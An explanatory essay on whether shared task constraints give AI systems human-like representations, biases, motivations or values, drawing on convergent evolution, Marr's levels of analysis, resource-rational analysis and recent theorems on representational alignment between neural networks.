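# Do shared task constraints make AI systems psychologically like humans?

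## The argument from shared constraints

Some neuroscientists and AI researchers make the shared-constraint argument when they find the same features in brains and in artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. Networks that learn to classify photographs develop detectors for edges at particular angles, as the visual cortex of mammals does. Engineers did not program these detectors in. Some networks that learn to keep track of their position develop grid-like codes for it, as rats do. One explanation is that brains and networks faced similar problems under similar limits, and that such problems have few good solutions. If so, findings about human minds may also hold for AI systems, perhaps beyond vision and navigation.

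Spelled out, the inference runs in four steps:

1. Two systems face the same task under similar limits.
2. Few solutions to that task work within those limits.
3. The process that shaped each system reached one of those few solutions.
4. Knowledge of one system is therefore evidence about the other.

A system's constraints matter as much as its task. A *constraint* is anything that narrows the set of workable solutions, including the data, the system's architecture (the fixed plan of its parts) and its supply of energy, time and memory. Two systems can share a task in name but few constraints. For example, a person and a network may both recognize dogs, but the person does it on the move and in bad light, while the network uses still photographs and a data centre's electricity. The person's brain uses about 20% of the body's resting energy and makes up about 2% of its mass, according to Dittrich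 and Kinne (2025) in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*.

Counting the solutions that exist does not establish that only a few could work, since others may be just as good and never have appeared. The number of workable solutions also depends on how finely one describes them. Almost anything that sees must register edges somehow, but far fewer things do it with the same arrangement of cells.

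Even when a task has few workable solutions, the process that shapes a system must be able to reach one of them from its starting point. The argument's conclusion also holds only for features that the constraints fixed. If a maze has one exit, for example, we know where everyone who solved it came out, but not what else they did on the way.

Philosophers of biology have already discussed much of this argument. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, identify three claims behind the view that evolution would produce similar outcomes if it ran again: that certain design problems are pervasive, that few solutions to them exist, and that selection can reach those solutions despite the body plan a lineage has inherited. These are close to the first three steps above. Currie (2013), in *Convergence as Evidence*, describes the remaining step as "analogous inferences",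 in which a biologist projects a pairing of trait and environment from one lineage onto another.

### Sharks, ichthyosaurs, dolphins and squid

*Convergent evolution* occurs when separate lineages independently evolve similar features. Sharks are fish, dolphins are mammals, and ichthyosaurs are extinct marine reptiles. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs both descended from land animals. Yet the fast swimmers in all three groups evolved a streamlined body that narrows towards a crescent-shaped tail fin.

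The resemblance extends to the skeleton. Motani and Shimada (2023), in *Skeletal convergence in thunniform sharks, ichthyosaurs, whales, and tunas*, compared the vertebrae of four groups of ocean cruisers: tunas, lamnid sharks (the porbeagle's family), the later, fish-shaped ichthyosaurs, and modern whales (including dolphins). All four share three skeletal features. One is a thick backbone. The widest vertebra averaged 9.1% of the length of the tail stem in the cruisers, against 4.9% in the other swimmers compared. The other two features help the spine bend at the joint just before the tail fin. Two further features appeared only in the sharks and ichthyosaurs, so even these four groups converged to different degrees.

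The task these animals shared may have been chasing fast prey through open water. Sharks, bony fish and reptiles already existed before the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, some 252 million years ago, but the fossil record holds no swimmer of this type from that time. Motani and Shimada suggest that the reason is food. All four groups mainly hunt fast fish and cephalopods (squid and their relatives), and this prey diversified most from the Jurassic onward. On this hypothesis, the physics of water alone was not enough to produce the shape.

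A second complication concerns drag. In *Effects of body plan evolution on the hydrodynamic drag and energy requirements*, Gutarra, Moon and colleagues (2019) simulated the flow of water past nine ichthyosaurs and a bottlenose dolphin, treating each animal as a rigid body moving at steady speed. For a given volume, the late torpedo-shaped ichthyosaurs had no significant advantage in drag over the early lizard-shaped ones. Size made the largest difference (doubling an animal's length cut its drag per unit of volume by about 55%), and swimming style also mattered. The torpedo shape is one of the clearest cases of convergence in biology, but pressure to reduce drag, the usual explanation, may not be its cause, at least in ichthyosaurs. So even when two systems have clearly converged, an observer can be wrong about which constraint they shared.

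Squid hunt in the same water but look different. They illustrate *contingency*, an outcome's dependence on events that could have gone otherwise. Powell and Mariscal distinguish a mild form, in which the event was likely anyway, from *radical* contingency, in which the outcome depends on events that would not recur in the vast majority of alternative histories. They add that contingency is always relative to a starting point. Animals that already have a spine may reliably evolve a torpedo-shaped body with a crescent tail, while the spine itself is an accident.

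The ancestors of squid had no spine. *Invertebrate Athletes* (O'Dor and Webber, 1991) recounts that their lineage has used jet propulsion for over 500 million years, and squid still swim mainly by squeezing water out through a funnel. This takes a lot of energy. To gain a forward momentum *p*, a swimmer has to push some mass *m* of water backwards with the same momentum, which gives the water an energy of *p*²/(2*m*). For the same momentum, pushing twice as much water takes half the energy. A fish's tail pushes a large mass slowly, whereas a squid shoots out a small mass fast. *Fish vs. Cephalopods*, a set of Caltech course notes, repeats a 1980s estimate that the best squid then studied used more than twice the energy of an average fish to travel half as fast.

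Squid have fins, but O'Dor and Webber explain why switching to them would not be easy. A wave along a squid's fin can probably travel only as fast as the muscle shortens, while a fish's bones provide leverage that lets the wave travel faster than the muscle shortens. They take squid as evidence that vertebrates' solutions are "local, not global, optima", meaning the best within reach of one body plan.

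The same animal is also one of the best examples of convergence. Squid and fish both have camera-like eyes with a single spherical lens, and the Caltech notes show that the optics leave little choice. A uniform ball with the focal length of these lenses would need a refractive index of 1.67, and the highest known in biological material is about 1.58. Even a glass ball of that strength would give a poor image except at a very small aperture. The only known solution is a lens whose refractive index changes from centre to edge. The retinas still differ, since a squid's light-sensitive cells face the light and a fish's face away from it. Yoshida, Ogura and colleagues (2015), in *Molecular Evidence for Convergence and Parallelism in Evolution of Complex Brains*, count specialized brain regions for learning and memory among the further convergences between cephalopods and vertebrates. Whether squid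 and fish converged therefore depends on whether we compare their lenses, retinas or propulsion, and there is no reason to expect the comparison between brains and networks to be simpler.

### Convergence, descent and copying

Similarity between two systems is evidence of constraint only if they developed it independently. A human arm and a bat's wing contain the same bones because both animals inherited them from a common ancestor. Biologists call this *homology*. It shows that the bones work well enough to be kept, but not that an arm or a wing needs them.

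Independence can fail in less obvious ways. Anolis lizards evolved the same specialized body forms on separate Caribbean islands, and some biologists treat the islands as repeated runs of one experiment. Powell and Mariscal reject this case as a test of deep constraints because the lizards began with very similar developmental machinery, which may have steered them to the same forms. They therefore give a few convergences between distantly related lineages more weight than dozens between closely related ones. Ant mimicry has evolved more than 70 times in insects and spiders, but it requires ants to mimic, so these cases are little evidence of what would evolve in a world without anything like ants.

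Two networks with the same architecture and the same training photographs are like the lizards. A brain and a network differ much more, which is why Dittrich and Kinne find their resemblance significant. Evolution, development and local changes between neurons produced the brain, while an explicit optimization procedure on digital hardware produced the network. They also give the rival explanation that brains and vision networks receive similar images, solve similar recognition tasks, and have architectures that favour certain features from the start. Both explanations appeal to shared constraints, but they differ on which constraints produce the resemblance, and therefore on how far it should extend to systems with other data and tasks.

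However, analogies between distant lineages are also less reliable. A master's thesis, *The Role of Analogy in Adaptive Explanation*, argues that history limits the effect of selection so strongly that biologists aren't justified in extending an adaptive explanation from one lineage to another by analogy alone. Its remedies include comparing close relatives and adding other kinds of evidence. Inferences between close relatives are safer, but their similarity is weaker evidence about constraints. Reasoning from humans to machines has the opposite problem, because the two are so distant that inferences by analogy are less safe.

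Two systems can also become alike because one copies the other. A student who copies a neighbour's exam will share the neighbour's mistakes, but this is not evidence that the questions forced both students to make them. Language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, so a human-like trait in one of them may be *imitation*, meaning similarity that arises because one system learned from the other's output. Such a trait may be real, but it does not show that the task required it.

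### Neural networks and the four optimizers

An *optimizer*, in the broad sense, is a process that gradually changes a system in ways that tend to raise or lower some measure. Four such processes matter for comparing people with AI.

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units arranged in successive *layers*. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the unit's *activation*, *a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*), where *f* is the fixed function, the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is an adjustable offset. The weights hold what the network has learned and normally stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input. The *loss* measures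 how wrong the network's output is, and training changes the weights to reduce it.

*Natural selection* involves no such calculation. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and the genes of the successful ones become more common over generations. Every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce, which is why squid could not simply replace jet propulsion with another way of swimming. Genes build a brain that can learn, rather than specifying what a person knows.

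*Learning within a lifetime* changes the connections between an individual's neurons over seconds to years. A child learns to expect a dropped cup to fall, and learns from one burn to keep away from the stove. The child starts with a brain that selection has equipped with hunger and pain, which help determine what counts as a good or bad outcome for the child.

*Gradient descent on a prediction loss* produces the basic abilities of a language model. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and 0.5 gives about 0.69. The training program then calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers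 the loss. In symbols, *w* becomes *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and *η* sets the size of the shift. Training repeats this over a vast amount of text. Gradient descent can pass through states that would end a lineage of animals, because a half-trained network can be useless for weeks and still be trained further.

In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts and receives a *reward*, a number for how well things went. The algorithm then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. A chess program, for example, can learn only from whether it won. In modern networks, gradient descent usually changes the weights in both reinforcement learning and prediction training, so the two differ mainly in that reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of a correct answer. Developers of language models commonly train on prediction first and add reinforcement learning afterwards.

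The four do not match up one to one. Reward and prediction errors also drive learning in animals, so lifetime learning looks like the natural counterpart of machine training. But a network starts from more or less random weights, so training also has to do some of what evolution has already done for a newborn.

### What might transfer

The findings that prompted the argument concern *representations*, the patterns of internal activity that encode an input or situation. When a woman recognizes her brother from the front and then from the side, the light on her retina differs greatly, but parts of her visual system respond in much the same way. Some researchers expect the representations of different systems to converge on much more than faces and edges. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a summary of a research programme on abstraction, Wentworth proposes that many different cognitive architectures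 converge on approximately the same abstract concepts, and that most human concepts are among them.

The link between task constraints and *biases* is less direct. A bias is a systematic lean in judgment or choice, such as guessing a higher price for wine after hearing an unrelated high number. Many biases seem to be by-products of shortcuts, which make sense for a *bounded agent*, one with limited time, memory, computation or information. The argument therefore gives reason to expect a human bias in an AI system only if the system and humans are short of the same resources.

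*Motivations*, such as hunger and emotions, are states that set what a system pursues at the moment and how urgently. A man who hears footsteps behind him at night attends to little else, and his heart speeds up. A *functional emotion* is an internal state that influences behavior as an emotion would. The term doesn't imply that the system feels anything. For motivations, the task that humans and machines would have to share is managing competing demands over time, with something at stake, rather than recognizing objects.

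*Terminal values*, the things an agent wants for their own sake, are furthest from the edge detectors. A mother wants her child to thrive and needs no further reason. If she wants money only for rent and school shoes, earning it is an *instrumental strategy*, something she does because it helps her get something else. For the argument to cover terminal values, the task and its constraints would have to narrow down an agent's ends as well as its means.

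## Levels of description

A person and a pocket calculator can both add 47 and 25. Whether they do the same thing depends on how we describe what they do. In his book *Vision*, the neuroscientist Marr (1982) distinguished three levels for describing any system that processes information. The *computational level* covers what the system computes and why. The *algorithmic level* covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the *algorithm*, or step-by-step procedure, that turns inputs into outputs. The *implementation level* covers the physical parts that carry out the steps.

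### The cash register

Marr's main example is a supermarket cash register. He explains why it adds prices, rather than multiplying them, with four rules that shoppers find fair and that together define addition. Buying nothing costs nothing. Neither reordering the goods nor splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately changes the total. Buying an item and returning it costs nothing overall.

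The rules of arithmetic leave open how to write the numbers. Thirty-seven is XXXVII in Roman numerals and 100101 in binary, and each system makes some facts easy to see and others hard. For example, powers of 10 are easy to recognize in decimal, and powers of 2 are easy to recognize in binary. Marr thought Roman numerals were so awkward for arithmetic that they held back Roman mathematics. *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices* (2008) modeled addition and multiplication with Roman and decimal numerals and found the two systems computationally similar, which suggests otherwise. Even in arithmetic, it is hard to tell by intuition how much a representation matters.

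The register may carry out its algorithm with gears or circuits, and a child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm with a pencil. Marr thought the levels constrain one another only loosely, but he thought hardware still mattered. A brain can easily have many connections because they grow individually and in three dimensions, and this suits algorithms that do many things at once. The conventional computers of his day had far fewer connections for their size, so algorithms that work one step at a time often suited them better.

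### Two ways to add

Suppose two clerks add 47 and 25. One works column by column, adding 7 and 5 to get 12, writing 2 and carrying 1, then adding 4, 2 and 1 to get 7. The other starts at 47 and counts up 25 times. Both answer 72, and as long as neither makes a mistake, we can't tell from their answers alone, however many sums they do, which clerk used which method.

Timing can distinguish a clerk who adds by counting from one who adds column by column. For 400 plus 300, the counting clerk needs 300 steps and the column clerk needs three. Their mistakes differ too. If the correct answer is 72, a column clerk in a hurry may forget to carry and answer 62, while a counting clerk who loses track will probably say 71 or 73.

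Marr used evidence of this kind. He wrote that different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" when they reach their limits or lack information they need. In 1976 he and Tomaso Poggio published an algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, which is how we see some kinds of depth. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use it, and that their second algorithm, from 1979, was roughly right. Both algorithms were based on the same theory of what the brain has to compute.

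### What a shared task leaves open

Sharing a task makes a person and a network alike only at the computational level. Edge detectors and grid-like codes are similarities in representation, so finding them in both is a further discovery. Marr gives some support to the idea that a task shapes its solutions. He expected us to learn more about perception from the problem being solved than from the hardware, and compared studying only neurons to studying bird flight through feathers alone. But he also thought that each level usually leaves a wide choice at the level below, which is a difficulty for the shared-constraint argument.

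The range of algorithms a system could use depends on more than its task. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, point out that many kinds of network can approximate any function, so in principle they could solve a task by any algorithm. Something besides the task must explain why trained networks often resemble brains. They distinguish physical details that *constrain* the algorithm from details that only *serve* whichever algorithm is running. In a computer, limited memory constrains the algorithm, while the chemical treatment of the silicon only serves it. They suspect that only a few of the brain's physical details constrain its algorithms, such as the energy its activity uses, but they describe this thesis as "a long way from substantiated".

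One of their examples, from Jarvis and colleagues, shows how a small change can alter the algorithm. A network receives two inputs and has to report whether exactly one of them is on. A third input also indicates the answer, and the experimenter can make this clue stronger or weaker. The network answers correctly either way, but its method changes. With a strong clue, it gets the answer from the clue, using two internal units. With a weak clue, it uses a separate unit for each of the four possible cases.

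People may also disagree about what the task is. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) uses language as an example. If the purpose of language is to structure thought, as Chomsky held, one might look for tree-like representations of grammar, but if it is communication, context and the limits of memory matter more. The claim that humans and language models share the task of language can therefore mean several different things.

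A cognitive bias usually belongs to the algorithmic level. A clerk who forgets to carry a digit is still trying to find the sum, and the error comes from the procedure and from hurrying. A shared task alone is therefore little reason to expect a shared bias.

The computational level takes terminal values as given, because we have to say what a system is trying to achieve before we can ask what the best solution is. If we assume that a nurse and an AI system both want patients to recover, the shared-constraint argument may suggest that they will find similar means, but it cannot show that they both want this, because we assumed it.

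### Can a goal be a solution?

The best reply is that goals can be solutions too. Marr derived the register's goal of addition from the four rules rather than assuming it. A biologist might likewise derive a mother's love for her child from the problem of leaving descendants, because a helpless infant is unlikely to survive without parental care. Her love is a terminal value, even though it evolved as one way to solve that problem.

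*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that earlier work applied Marr's levels to the learning process. For a system that learns from reward, the computational level is then the task of choosing actions that maximize a given reward. One can also apply the levels to the trained network. If that network pursues anything, training produced the pursuit, and similar training pressures might produce similar pursuits.

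This reply shows that the argument can have a goal as its conclusion, but only if we add the premise that similar problems shaped the goals of both systems. Natural selection favoured leaving descendants, while language model training favours predicting text and earning reward. Anyone who wants to infer shared values must show that these problems are alike in the relevant respects and that few sets of goals would solve them. The explanation also has to take some goals as given. Marr's rules hold because shops and customers want bills to work that way. A shop that gives a discount for bulk purchases breaks the rule about two piles, so its register must compute something other than a plain sum.

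### The best algorithm on a budget

A theory of the ideal solution predicts no biases, since an ideal reasoner has none. A theory of algorithms can accommodate almost any bias, because there are so many algorithms to choose from. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, propose a level between the two. Their method, *resource-rational analysis*, has four steps:

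1. State the problem and its ideal solution.
2. State which basic operations the mind can perform and what each one costs.
3. Find the algorithm that makes the best trade between accuracy and cost, given those operations.
4. Compare its predictions with behavior, and revise the assumptions if they fail.

For the third step they define the *value of computation*, the expected benefit of thinking minus its cost:

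VOC(*c*) = E[ maxₐ E[*Q*(*s*, *a*) | *B*] ] − cost(*c*)

Here *c* is a sequence of basic operations and *B* is what the agent believes after carrying them out. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. The agent does not know *Q* exactly, so it picks the action that looks best given its beliefs. Thinking is worthwhile when it improves that choice enough to justify the computation. The rewards come from outside the formula, so this level also takes values as given.

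A guessing game shows how a bias can follow from limited sampling. Suppose a light comes on at the left 70% of the time and at the right 30% of the time. Someone who always guesses left will be correct 70% of the time. But suppose a mind can consult its knowledge only by drawing samples, imagining one outcome at a time with the same frequencies as the light. With one sample per guess, it guesses left 70% of the time and is correct in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. Guessing the majority of three samples raises this to about 61%. If sampling takes time, the extra three percentage points may not be worth it.

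A mind that draws one sample will guess each outcome in proportion to its probability, although always guessing the most likely outcome would win more often. Griffiths and colleagues report that Vul and colleagues found the best number of samples to be surprisingly close to one, over a wide range of realistic assumptions about the time or effort each sample takes. A related analysis predicts anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first guess.

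The method can predict biases because assumptions about the computational resources each operation uses identify one algorithm, and that algorithm has characteristic errors. A machine that could get the exact probabilities without using any resources would gain nothing by matching its choices to them, even if it played the same game for the same prize. So before arguing from shared constraints that an AI system will have a human bias, we would have to know its basic operations and the resources they use.

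The method's main weakness is that researchers can adjust the assumed resource demands until a model fits human behavior, which explains less than fixing those demands beforehand. The method also assumes that evolution, development and learning have led the system to use its resources well. Griffiths and colleagues claim only that the method works to the extent that this is true.

### Language models on three levels

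*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies all three of Marr's levels to language models. At the implementation level, researchers can replace activations inside a network and see how its output changes. At the algorithmic level, they can study the model's errors and similarity judgments, as psychologists do with people. At the computational level, they have an advantage over people who study brains, because developers chose the training objective and wrote it down.

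McCoy and colleagues predicted from that objective that a model that learned to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where this should not matter. GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. A person and GPT-4 may both be counting letters, but GPT-4 was shaped by the task of predicting text. The result shows that a bias can come from the task that shaped a system as well as from a shortage of memory or time, though it doesn't measure how well current models count.

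Other errors are more like ours. Models that process both images and text easily find an object that stands out from the rest. They do worse when the target differs only in its combination of features, such as a red circle among red squares and blue circles, and worse still as the number of objects grows. They also sometimes attach a colour to the wrong shape. People make the same mistakes when they have to take in many objects at once. Ku and colleagues therefore suggest that both people and models handle objects in parallel and reuse the same features for different objects. These shared mistakes are better evidence of a shared algorithm than equal accuracy would be. Imitation also seems less likely to explain them, since people probably do not write down many such mistakes.

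GPT-4's probability estimates for related events break the rules of probability in much the same pattern as human estimates. Language models, like people, are also more likely to judge an argument valid when its conclusion is believable. Shared limits could explain both results, but so could training on text written by people who reason this way.

Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the line between Marr's levels of algorithm and implementation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which concerns consciousness in AI, divides the implementation level into three: the system's internal causal structure, the functions of the living organism, and the organism's connection to its environment. These distinctions matter more for hunger or fear than for arithmetic, because hunger and fear help an animal manage its body and surroundings.

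### Two clocks

Even a close match between a network and a brain may not show that they work alike. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) reconstruct a common argument in neuroscience: if a model correlates with human behavior or brain activity, it does what humans do; the model correlates; therefore it does what humans do. The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin reject its first premise. They think only the converse is true, that if a model does what humans do, it will correlate with human data. Inferring from the correlation that the model does what humans do would then *affirm the consequent*, like concluding from a wet street that it must have rained.

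They add that researchers do not consistently believe the first premise. Some networks label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change to the image that people cannot see. If correlation with human data guaranteed human-like processing, this failure should be evidence against the correlation. Researchers usually look for something to fix in the model instead.

Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks that look identical from outside, one clockwork and one digital. Both tell the time, but it would be a mistake to infer that the digital clock needs winding because the clockwork one does.

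This is logically correct, but scientists rarely claim that their evidence proves a mechanism. More often they infer the best explanation, and Guest and Martin accept that such inferences have the same form as the fallacy. They also object that the field may not yet have good explanations to choose from. A match is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism when it would have been unlikely if the mechanisms differed. Any working clock shows the right time, so the fact that two clocks agree is almost no evidence that they work the same way. If both ran slow in hot weather, as a pendulum clock does when its rod expands, we would have some reason to suspect that both have pendulums. *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) defends neural networks partly because they make testable predictions for any input, which gives researchers many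 chances to look for revealing mismatches.

The clocks illustrate *multiple realizability*, the principle that different physical mechanisms can perform the same function. Hilary Putnam made it famous in *Psychological Predicates* (1967). He argued that if a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry while their brains are in different physical states, then hunger is not identical to any one kind of brain state. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999) that such arguments use different levels of detail for the two, describing hunger loosely enough to cover both animals but brain states so finely that even two people's would differ. Neuroscientists, by contrast, often identify the same brain area in different species despite differences in detail.

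Neither position rules out convergence between brains and AI systems, since shared limits may exclude most mechanisms that could otherwise perform a function. But what we can predict from a match depends on how detailed it is. If a brain and a network both detect edges, we may expect both to respond to the outline of a cup. We would need a more detailed match before expecting the same optical illusions to fool them.

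## Theories of why solutions converge or differ

The shared-constraint argument assumes that few solutions to a task work within given limits. Sharks and squid make this plausible for some features and implausible for others, but we can't tell from examples alone what to expect from a new pair of systems. Some researchers have therefore looked for general reasons why solutions should be alike, and others have proved that they can differ.

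### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed the *contravariance principle*, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has and the more alike any two of them are likely to be. A network that only has to distinguish a large square from a small triangle could count dark pixels, detect a right angle or check a single point near the edge of the image. None of these methods would help much in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.

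We can call task A harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. By this definition, a harder task cannot have more solutions than an easier one. But the definition has limited use. It can't rank recognizing faces against folding laundry, because a system that does one may fail at the other. Even a small set of solutions can also be varied. For example, tails and jets are both among the few ways to swim fast.

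### From matching layers to matching units

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, try to prove that the solutions to a hard task must also be alike. They compare two networks layer by layer, using the sums that the units compute before applying their fixed function. Two layers are in *weak alignment* if one formula converts the sums in network A into those in network B for every input in the task, without losing information:

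z_B = T z_A + a

Here z_A and z_B are the lists of sums, T is a table of multipliers and a is a list of offsets. This conversion is called an *affine map*, and it allows each unit in B to correspond to a mixture of many units in A. In *strong alignment*, each unit in A corresponds to its own unit in B, and their values differ at most by a constant factor.

Suppose network A has one unit with the value *p* and one with the value *q*, while network B has one unit with the value *p* + *q* and one with the value *p* − *q*. The networks are weakly aligned, because we can work out either pair of values from the other, but not strongly aligned, because no unit in A matches a unit in B.

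Both networks now apply the function that turns negative numbers into zero. If *p* = −1 and *q* = 0, both networks output 0 and 0. If *p* = 0 and *q* = −1, A still outputs 0 and 0, but B outputs 0 and 1. Because A's outputs are the same in both cases and B's are different, no formula can convert A's outputs into B's. If B's next layer gives any weight to the second unit, weak alignment fails at that layer. More generally, the function bends at zero, and an affine map can't remove the bend or move it elsewhere.

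So if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after such a step, their units must match too. Yamins and Nayebi prove this for every unit that the network *uses*, meaning that its value crosses zero on some of the task's inputs and the next layer gives it some weight. They also derive a minimum for the share of A's units that have a partner in B:

matched share ≥ *m*/*d*

Here *d* is the layer's width in units, and *m* is the fewest of those units that a network of this design could use and still do the task to the required accuracy. If the task requires 60 units and the layer has 100, at least 60% of the layer's units must have a partner. If the layer has 1,000 units, that minimum falls to 6%. The real share may be higher, since a network may use more units than the task requires.

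This theorem assumes weak alignment in two successive layers. A further theorem assumes it only in the final layer and shows that the match then extends back through the earlier ones. The idea is that if the networks differed early on, each nonlinear step would increase the difference, and they could not end up with the same output. Yamins and Nayebi call this *zippering*, after a pattern that Thobani and colleagues had found in image networks with different random starting weights. These networks matched closely before each nonlinear step, diverged after it, and matched again in the next layer. ChatGPT-5.5-Pro supplied some of the key ideas for the zippering proofs, which the two researchers say they checked themselves.

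To match in the final layer, two networks must rate the alternatives the same way as well as agree on the correct answer. If both label every photograph of a dog correctly, but one ranks "wolf" second and the other ranks "fox" second, the theorem would not apply to them.

### Do brains and large models qualify?

No real pair of networks is perfectly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions of their theorems, in which the guaranteed share of matched units shrinks with the square of the mismatch. The size of this reduction depends on constants they have not calculated, so we can't yet say what the theorems guarantee for any actual brain or model.

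The zippering theorems also require both networks to be *minimal*, which roughly means that no layer contains redundant units. The bound depends on the number of units in a layer, and a large AI model with billions of weights can use most of its units even if many of its weights are redundant. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that *m*/*d* is often moderate or high. They argue that the extra capacity must be useful because language models keep improving as developers make them larger and give them more data. This is some evidence that the models use their units, but it doesn't show that the task requires most of them.

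They speculate that evolution favours minimal networks in brains because these save energy. That is plausible, given how much energy a brain uses. But an animal also has to survive the death of some of its neurons, which is a reason to have spare ones.

Finally, the networks need similar designs. Yamins and Nayebi extend some results to networks with different numbers of layers, and to *transformers*, the design behind most language models. In a transformer, units should match in the parts that do nonlinear processing, but not in the *residual stream*, the running total to which those parts add their results. Brains differ more from these networks, because they have feedback loops and their neurons communicate in pulses.

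Even if a brain and a network met all these conditions, the guarantee would cover only what their shared task requires. If that task is labelling photographs, the guarantee would not cover fear, because the task does not require it.

### Same output, different representation

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show how much freedom a task can leave. They study a network that multiplies its input by one table of weights, W₁, and multiplies the result by another, W₂. The numbers in between are its *hidden activations*. The network has no nonlinear step, and for every table *G* whose effect can be reversed,

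W₂W₁ = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)

The first layer can scramble its activations in any reversible way without changing the output for any input, as long as the second layer unscrambles them.

One network could add 47 and 25 by holding each number in its own hidden unit and summing them. Another could hold 72 in one unit and 25 in the other, and output only the first unit's value. Both would answer 72, and both would get any other sum right. Although their hidden units hold different values, the networks are weakly aligned because *G* itself converts one set of activations into the other.

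Weak alignment can also fail if one network keeps information that the task doesn't need. Suppose a third network holds only the sum, 72. We can predict its activations from the first network's, but we can't recover 47 and 25 from 72. Braun and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they predicted one network's activations from another's by linear regression, a method neuroscientists often use to compare networks with brains. The result depended more on whether the networks had kept irrelevant information than on whether they computed the same function.

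Braun and colleagues studied a network that learned where items belong in a hierarchy. They found weights that did this with the lowest possible error while the hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. The similarities between these points contained no information about the hierarchy.

They then worked out that requiring resistance to noise in the *weights* makes the representation reflect the task. Requiring resistance to noise in the input does not, and neither does requiring good performance on new data, because an elephant-shaped solution can perform just as well. For example, a network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b* returns the input unchanged whenever *ab* = 1. If both weights vary slightly at random and the input is 1, the expected squared error is roughly proportional to *a*² + *b*². This sum is 2 when both weights are 1 and 100.01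 when they are 10 and 0.1, so the second network is about fifty times as sensitive to noise in its weights, although both give the same output without noise.

In the two-layer network, the solutions that best resist such noise all have the same pattern of similarities between items, which the training data determine. Keeping the weights as small as possible also determines the pattern, but it is usually a different one. So two networks can compute the same function but have different representations, even when the task and some constraint fully determine each representation.

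Networks with nonlinear steps also have some freedom to vary their internal activity without changing their outputs. Braun and colleagues trained one to recognize handwritten digits, then altered it until its activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. It still assigned every training image to the same digit as before. Brains may have similar freedom, since an animal's neural response to a stimulus can drift over time while its behavior remains stable.

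None of this contradicts Yamins and Nayebi. The linear network has no nonlinearities to force its units to align. The two-elephant network had to give the same labels, but not the same scores for every digit. Braun and colleagues' other changes preserved the output exactly, but several did so by adding unneeded units, which minimality excludes. Both papers suggest that something besides the task has to limit the spare capacity.

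Brains and artificial neural networks could share a pressure to resist noise in their weights. Connections between neurons fluctuate, so brains benefit from tolerating that noise. A digital network's weights normally stay fixed in use, but training methods that favour small weights may have a similar effect. Braun and colleagues treat this as one possible explanation of the similarities between brains and networks, and warn against assuming that systems with the same function also share a representation.

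### One model of reality

These results mostly concern networks that do the same task. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the bolder claim that AI models trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the world outside. Photographs and sentences are like different shadows of the same events.

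Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks represented images in more similar ways. Language models that were better at predicting text also resembled vision models more closely, although the similarity reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) describes a later study of what such scores mean, whose findings were more complex.

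Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. The first is the number of tasks, since fewer representations work for a hundred tasks than for ten. This is the contravariance principle again. The second is capacity. If a best representation exists, two large models can both reach it, while two small models may be unable to express it and may learn different substitutes. But large models can also express many solutions that are more complicated, so Huh and colleagues propose a third cause, a bias towards simplicity. They think it steers networks to the simplest solution that fits the data, and more strongly as the networks grow.

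Convergence here depends largely on the bias towards simplicity. In Yamins and Nayebi's bound, widening a layer weakens the guarantee unless the task also forces the layer to use more units. Without a preference for simple solutions, greater capacity would let two models differ more.

Huh and colleagues also prove that different kinds of data can lead to the same representation in an idealized world. A model there learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together or came from unrelated moments. The best such model represents observations so that their similarity is, apart from a constant,

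log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ]

where P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur together. Suppose smoke and fire each appear in 1% of scenes, and together in 0.5%. They then coincide 50 times as often as they would by chance, and the natural logarithm of 50 is about 3.9. A model that learned from pictures and one that learned from descriptions would both arrive at 3.9.

However, the proof requires every event to have exactly one picture and one description, neither of which loses any information. Real data don't meet this condition, since a sentence can't convey everything about a solar eclipse, and it's hard to photograph the thought "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues suggest that when two sources contain different information, the models can converge only as far as the information overlaps. In line with this, they found that language models resembled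 vision models more closely when the captions were more detailed.

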